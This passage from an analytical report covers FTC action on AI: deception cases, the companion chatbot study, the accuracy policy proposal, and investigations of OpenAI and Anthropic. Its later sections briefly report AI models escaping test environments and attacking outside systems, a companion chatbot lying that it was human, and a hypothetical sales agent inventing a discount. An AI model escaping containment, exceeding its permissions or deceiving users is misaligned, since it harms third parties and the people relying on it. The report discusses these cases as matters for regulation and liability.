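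The FTC also charged the two smaller firms under the means and instrumentalities theory, months after it rejected that charge against Rytr. It alleged that they had given Cox misleading sales material, which is the first of the three situations the commissioners listed when they cancelled the Rytr order. The FTC therefore still applies the theory in AI cases, at least where the supplier wrote the deceptive material itself.

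### Comparison with the 2024 cases

| Case | Chair when it began | Main claim at issue | Payment | Other main terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoNotPay | Khan | Its chatbot could replace a lawyer | $193,000 | Evidence for future claims, notice to subscribers |
| FBA Machine | Khan | Buyers would earn a guaranteed income | Assets towards a $15.7 million judgment | Ban on selling business opportunities |
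| Workado | Almost certainly Khan | Its detector was 98 percent accurate | None | Evidence for future claims, notice to subscribers |
| Air AI | Unknown, but Ferguson's FTC sued | Buyers would earn large sums or get refunds | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment | Ban on selling business opportunities |
| "Active Listening" | Probably Khan | AI targeted advertisements using overheard conversations | $930,000 | No false claims about the service, voice data or consent |

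The legal theories barely changed. DoNotPay and Workado both sold a working product without testing whether it did what they advertised, and the FTC imposed similar terms on both, apart from the payment. The Air AI case resembles the online-store cases from Operation AI Comply. The FTC had brought that type of case even earlier, in August 2023, when it sued Automators AI over stores supposedly powered by AI. The company's owners later surrendered millions of dollars in assets.

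In *FTC Files New "AI Washing" Case*, the law firm Perkins Coie called the Air AI case the third of its kind under Trump and found no new legal theory in it. "AI washing" means making unfounded claims about what an AI product can do. The firm also noted that the FTC treats businesses, especially small ones, as consumers it can protect. Small businesses were the main victims in the Air AI and "Active Listening" cases.

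Unlike Khan's case against IntelliVision, none of these later cases involves a claim about bias. But a handful of cases is too few to show that Ferguson's FTC avoids such claims.

DiResta describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. This distinction explains why the agency treated Rytr and Workado differently. It is less clear in practice, since the FTC had to examine what Workado's detector could do before it could call the advertising false.

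### Small sellers and small recoveries

One objection to these cases is that they mostly reach minor companies and return little money. Workado was reselling access to a student project, and Air AI had run out of money a year before the FTC sued it. In a speech on March 12, 2026, Mufarrige (2026) named returning money to misled consumers as a priority, but the Air AI settlement that the FTC announced twelve days later was for $50,000.

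Cox is an exception on both counts because it is a large company and is paying most of a meaningful sum. Workado is paying nothing, but that also matters less than it might seem, because a customer who subscribed for the whole period would have spent less than $600.

The FTC's delay in the Air AI case is harder to defend. At least four customers or other private plaintiffs sued the company in 2024, and it failed to answer at least three of those suits. The FTC might have recovered far more if it had acted then. Khan was still chair at the time, so Ferguson was only partly responsible for the delay.

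The FTC replies that false claims also hurt honest companies. Mufarrige argued in the Workado case that they make it harder for legitimate AI providers to reach customers. This argument works well for products like AI detectors, whose accuracy buyers can't easily check. A company that honestly advertises 75 percent accuracy will lose sales to one that falsely advertises 98 percent, and an order that stops the false claim helps the honest company even if nobody gets a refund. The argument is weaker for Air AI, whose buyers mainly needed their money back. The ban may protect future buyers from the same owners, but it doesn't help people still repaying the loans they took out to pay Air AI, some at interest rates of up to 24.99 percent.

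## The companion chatbot study and later action on large AI developers

Most of the companies in the deception cases were small. When Ferguson's FTC turned to the biggest chatbot developers in 2025, it opened a study instead of suing. On September 11, 2025, it sent compulsory 6(b) orders to seven companies, asking how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. According to the FTC, the recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Elon Musk's xAI. Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador approved the orders 3-0.

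### What the companies had to answer

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* defines a companion product as any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational advice or entertainment. The definition covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as apps built around fictional characters. The companies had 45 days to respond, and most of the questions covered the period since January 2022.

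| Subject | What each company had to provide |
| --- | --- |
| Monetisation | Monthly revenue and profit for each product, revenue by age group, and any link the company had drawn between revenue and how much people use the chatbot |
| Character design | How it designs, approves and withdraws characters, the 100 most popular in each age group, and the hidden instructions behind the top 25 |
| Testing | Its checks for harm before and after release, the safeguards it considered, and why it rejected some of them |
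| Age limits | How it verifies or estimates ages, which methods it rejected, and what it does when a user appears to be a minor |
| Data use | What personal information it collects and infers from conversations, how long it keeps the data, and who receives it |

The answers about rejected safeguards could be the most useful, because only the company knows which parental controls it tested and dropped, and why. The FTC also asked for records of concerns that the companies' staff had raised, and asked each company to explain how it decided how much sexual content to allow, including for minors.

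The agency asked for the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of time spent chatting in each age group. An average would hide the heaviest users, who are probably most at risk. The 95th percentile is the minimum time spent by users in the top 5 percent.

The age breakdown the FTC requested separated children under 13, teenagers and adults aged 18 to 24, but put everyone aged 25 or older into one group. In a February letter, Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) urged the agency to examine older users too. They described a man weakened by a stroke whose AI companion repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet. The FTC's breakdown would put a user like him in the same group as a healthy 30-year-old.

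### Three commissioners, three emphases

*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) describes the events behind the study. In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT at length, died by suicide, and a lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the chatbot encouraged him. Newspapers had also reported that several companies' chatbots held sexual conversations with underage users, and that Meta's internal guidance allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. In August, 44 state attorneys general warned 13 companies that they would "be held accountable for their decisions", according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025).

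Ferguson said that protecting children online was "a top priority" and that "fostering innovation" was too. He said the FTC should consider how chatbots affect children while making sure the United States stays a global leader in AI.

*Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) opens with Trump's policy of AI dominance and the AI Action Plan's call to remove unnecessary regulatory barriers before turning to children. But Holyoak had publicly urged a study of companion chatbots since the spring, before the plan existed. She was troubled by reports that companies might have released these products despite warnings from their employees.

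Meador cited the AI Action Plan too, but as a reason to look more closely. He pointed to the White House's concession that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. He called chatbots "products like any other" and wrote that if later investigations showed a violation, the Commission "should not hesitate to act". Neither of his colleagues made such a direct commitment to enforcement when they announced the study.

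### What the study can produce, and when

DLA Piper explained that the FTC does not use the answers to a 6(b) study for law enforcement, although they can influence which cases it later pursues. If the staff saw signs of a violation, the FTC would probably open a separate investigation and demand evidence again, as Meador described. Recipients can petition the agency to narrow or cancel an order.

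In its published report, the FTC must present confidential business information in aggregate or anonymously, so parents might learn that some companies rejected a particular safeguard but not which ones.

The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that he expected to release the report "sometime next year", meaning 2027. He said the companies were cooperating and data was already arriving. The original deadline for complete answers had passed months earlier, so the FTC had probably granted extensions or accepted answers in stages.

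A 2027 report would still be quick, since Ferguson put the usual time for a 6(b) study at about five years. He said the FTC had chosen only a few companies because he didn't want the industry to have changed by the time the study was finished. One recipient, Character.AI, may already have changed a great deal. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a bankruptcy filing and a $10 million offer for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories.

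Ferguson hopes the report will give Congress and state legislatures evidence to work with. By June, at least seven states had already restricted how chatbots interact with minors, and families had filed at least 20 wrongful death suits against AI companies, according to MLex. Ferguson praised Florida's attorney general for suing OpenAI, but said of his own agency, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement."

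That caution makes sense for questions about design, such as whether a character that begs a teenager not to log off causes substantial injury. Nobody has good data on this, and the companies hold most of what exists. The FTC has less reason to be cautious about false safety claims. It did not need to study the AI detection industry before comparing Workado's advertising with the company's evidence, and it could compare a chatbot maker's safety claims with the maker's internal tests in the same way. A group of state attorneys general brought a case of this kind on October 14, 2026, suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety.

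### The proposed policy statement on accuracy

The FTC moved faster on ideological bias. On July 1, 2026, eight days after MLex published Ferguson's interview, the agency proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which Ferguson and Meador approved 2-0. The statement was still months late, because Trump had ordered the FTC in December 2025 to publish one within 90 days, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026).

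The agency argues that AI companies have marketed their systems, directly or by implication, as aiming for the best answer they can give, so users reasonably expect truthful and accurate answers. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may therefore be deceiving them. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* lists some of the FTC's examples, including adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users.

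Suppose a bank uses an AI system to rank loan applicants by risk of default, and the developer has quietly adjusted the system so that different ethnic groups receive similar average scores. Under the proposal, the developer may have deceived the bank, because the bank wanted the most accurate ranking and received one shaped by another goal. DiResta explains that an honest error in the ranking would not be deceptive by itself, unless the developer had misrepresented how often such errors occur. The developer could avoid the problem by clearly and prominently disclosing the adjustment to the bank, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

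The FTC aimed the proposal partly at state AI laws, especially Colorado's. It argued that a company that steers its system to comply with state law can still violate Section 5. It also argued that the FTC Act implicitly overrides conflicting state laws.

Colorado is an awkward example because the legislature had already repealed the ban on "algorithmic discrimination" in its original AI law, according to Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). In May 2026, weeks before the original law was due to take effect, the state replaced it with a lighter one that focuses on disclosure, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reported. The FTC suggested that even the new version may conflict with federal law.

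The FTC's position on disclosure weakens this argument. If a company can cure the deception by disclosing how it steers its model, it can obey both the state and the FTC by making that disclosure. A conflict would arise only if a state required the steering and also prevented the company from disclosing it. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, also told the FTC that the established forms of implied pre-emption fit the FTC Act poorly.

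State attorneys general disputed the premise about what users expect, arguing in their comment that AI outputs are not inherently neutral because companies have always shaped them (State Attorneys General, 2026). On this view, there is no untouched, accurate answer for a company to suppress. This argument goes too far for simple factual questions, but it is a strong point about contested ones, where any choice of training data or instructions favours some answers over others.

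Other critics objected on free speech grounds. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) cited *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court said it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, EFF staff members Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

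The FTC's defence is that it would police what companies tell their users, and that companies could still build a slanted model if they disclosed the slant. This defence is strong against a company that advertises a neutral model and secretly skews it, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. It is weaker when the FTC infers a promise of neutrality from the nature of the product, because the agency would then have to decide what an unslanted answer looks like before it could accuse a company of departing from it.

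There is little evidence for that inferred promise. In June, Ferguson told MLex that the chatbot study would help the agency understand what consumers expect, and that the FTC should learn this before bringing chatbot cases. In July, without waiting for the study, he and Meador told the whole industry what consumers expect. They had also faulted Khan's FTC in the Rytr order for making claims about users without evidence.

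The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version. Even a final statement would not bind courts. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The proposal may still affect companies because few developers want to be the test case.

### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others

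On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the risks their technology may pose to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Two weeks later, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information about potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The spokesperson declined to say more.

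Most of the other details come from unnamed sources. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, relied on one person familiar with the matter, who said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The source also said the FTC planned to make top executives testify and would later send demands to outside AI organisations.

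One of those organisations may be METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites a CBS report that the FTC planned to request information from METR, but *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes it as a subject of the investigation. METR seems more likely to be a source of evidence, because it tests other organisations' models and the FTC Act generally doesn't cover genuine nonprofits.

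News reports linked the investigation to incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments and attacked outside computer systems. These incidents probably explain the urgency and content of the subpoenas, but not why the investigation began. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed the best-known incident on July 21. If so, the FTC opened it within about a month of Ferguson's interview about studying chatbots before taking enforcement action against them.

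The FTC has accused neither company of breaking the law. If it brings a case, a deception claim may be the easier route. The reported demand for marketing materials would let the agency compare what the companies said about safety with what they knew. Both companies also signed a safety pledge at the White House on September 29, and a company that publicly promises safeguards it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can enforce such commitments.

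An unfairness claim would cover the incidents themselves, but the FTC would need to show substantial injury to consumers. That could be difficult if an unreleased model broke into a company's servers and no member of the public lost money or data.

Ferguson has not started advocating for new AI rules. He accused AI companies of frightening Americans to win a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, according to Walker. But he also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's new AI task force, which gives him a direct role in White House policy towards the companies his agency is investigating.

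### Who answers for an AI agent

On September 25, 2026, five days before the FTC confirmed the investigation, Ferguson spoke at a Reuters event about liability for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He argued that companies describe agents in human terms partly to escape responsibility for what the agents do. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" He thought existing consumer protection and product liability law should be tried before Congress writes new laws.

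Zweifel-Keegan compared these remarks with Ferguson's Rytr dissent, which opposed punishing the maker of a writing tool for what its customers might do with it. The two positions are compatible in the clearest cases. A Rytr subscriber who posted a fake review would have made a separate decision to deceive, so Ferguson wanted proof that Rytr knew or had reason to know about it. When a developer runs its own agent in a test and the agent breaks into another company's system, no customer is involved, and the developer chose the task, the permissions and the safeguards. Ferguson treats software as a tool in both cases, so the AI developer can be held liable as the user of its tool, while Rytr is protected because it only supplied one.

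His comparison is less helpful when an agent does something nobody asked for, as happened in the escape incidents. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws fit this situation badly because they require a person to have intended the access. Section 5 has no such requirement. In an unfairness case, the FTC could ask whether the developer's precautions were reasonable, as it did with Rite Aid's cameras, but it would have to prove injury to consumers.

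The hardest case involves a customer who gives an agent a lawful instruction. For example, a shop might tell a sales agent to win back former subscribers, and the agent might invent a discount. Under Ferguson's September reasoning, the shop is responsible for the false offer because it put the agent to work. The Rytr order would protect the developer unless the developer knew or had reason to know that its product would be used to deceive people. A developer that has seen its agents invent offers in testing would struggle to claim it had no reason to know.
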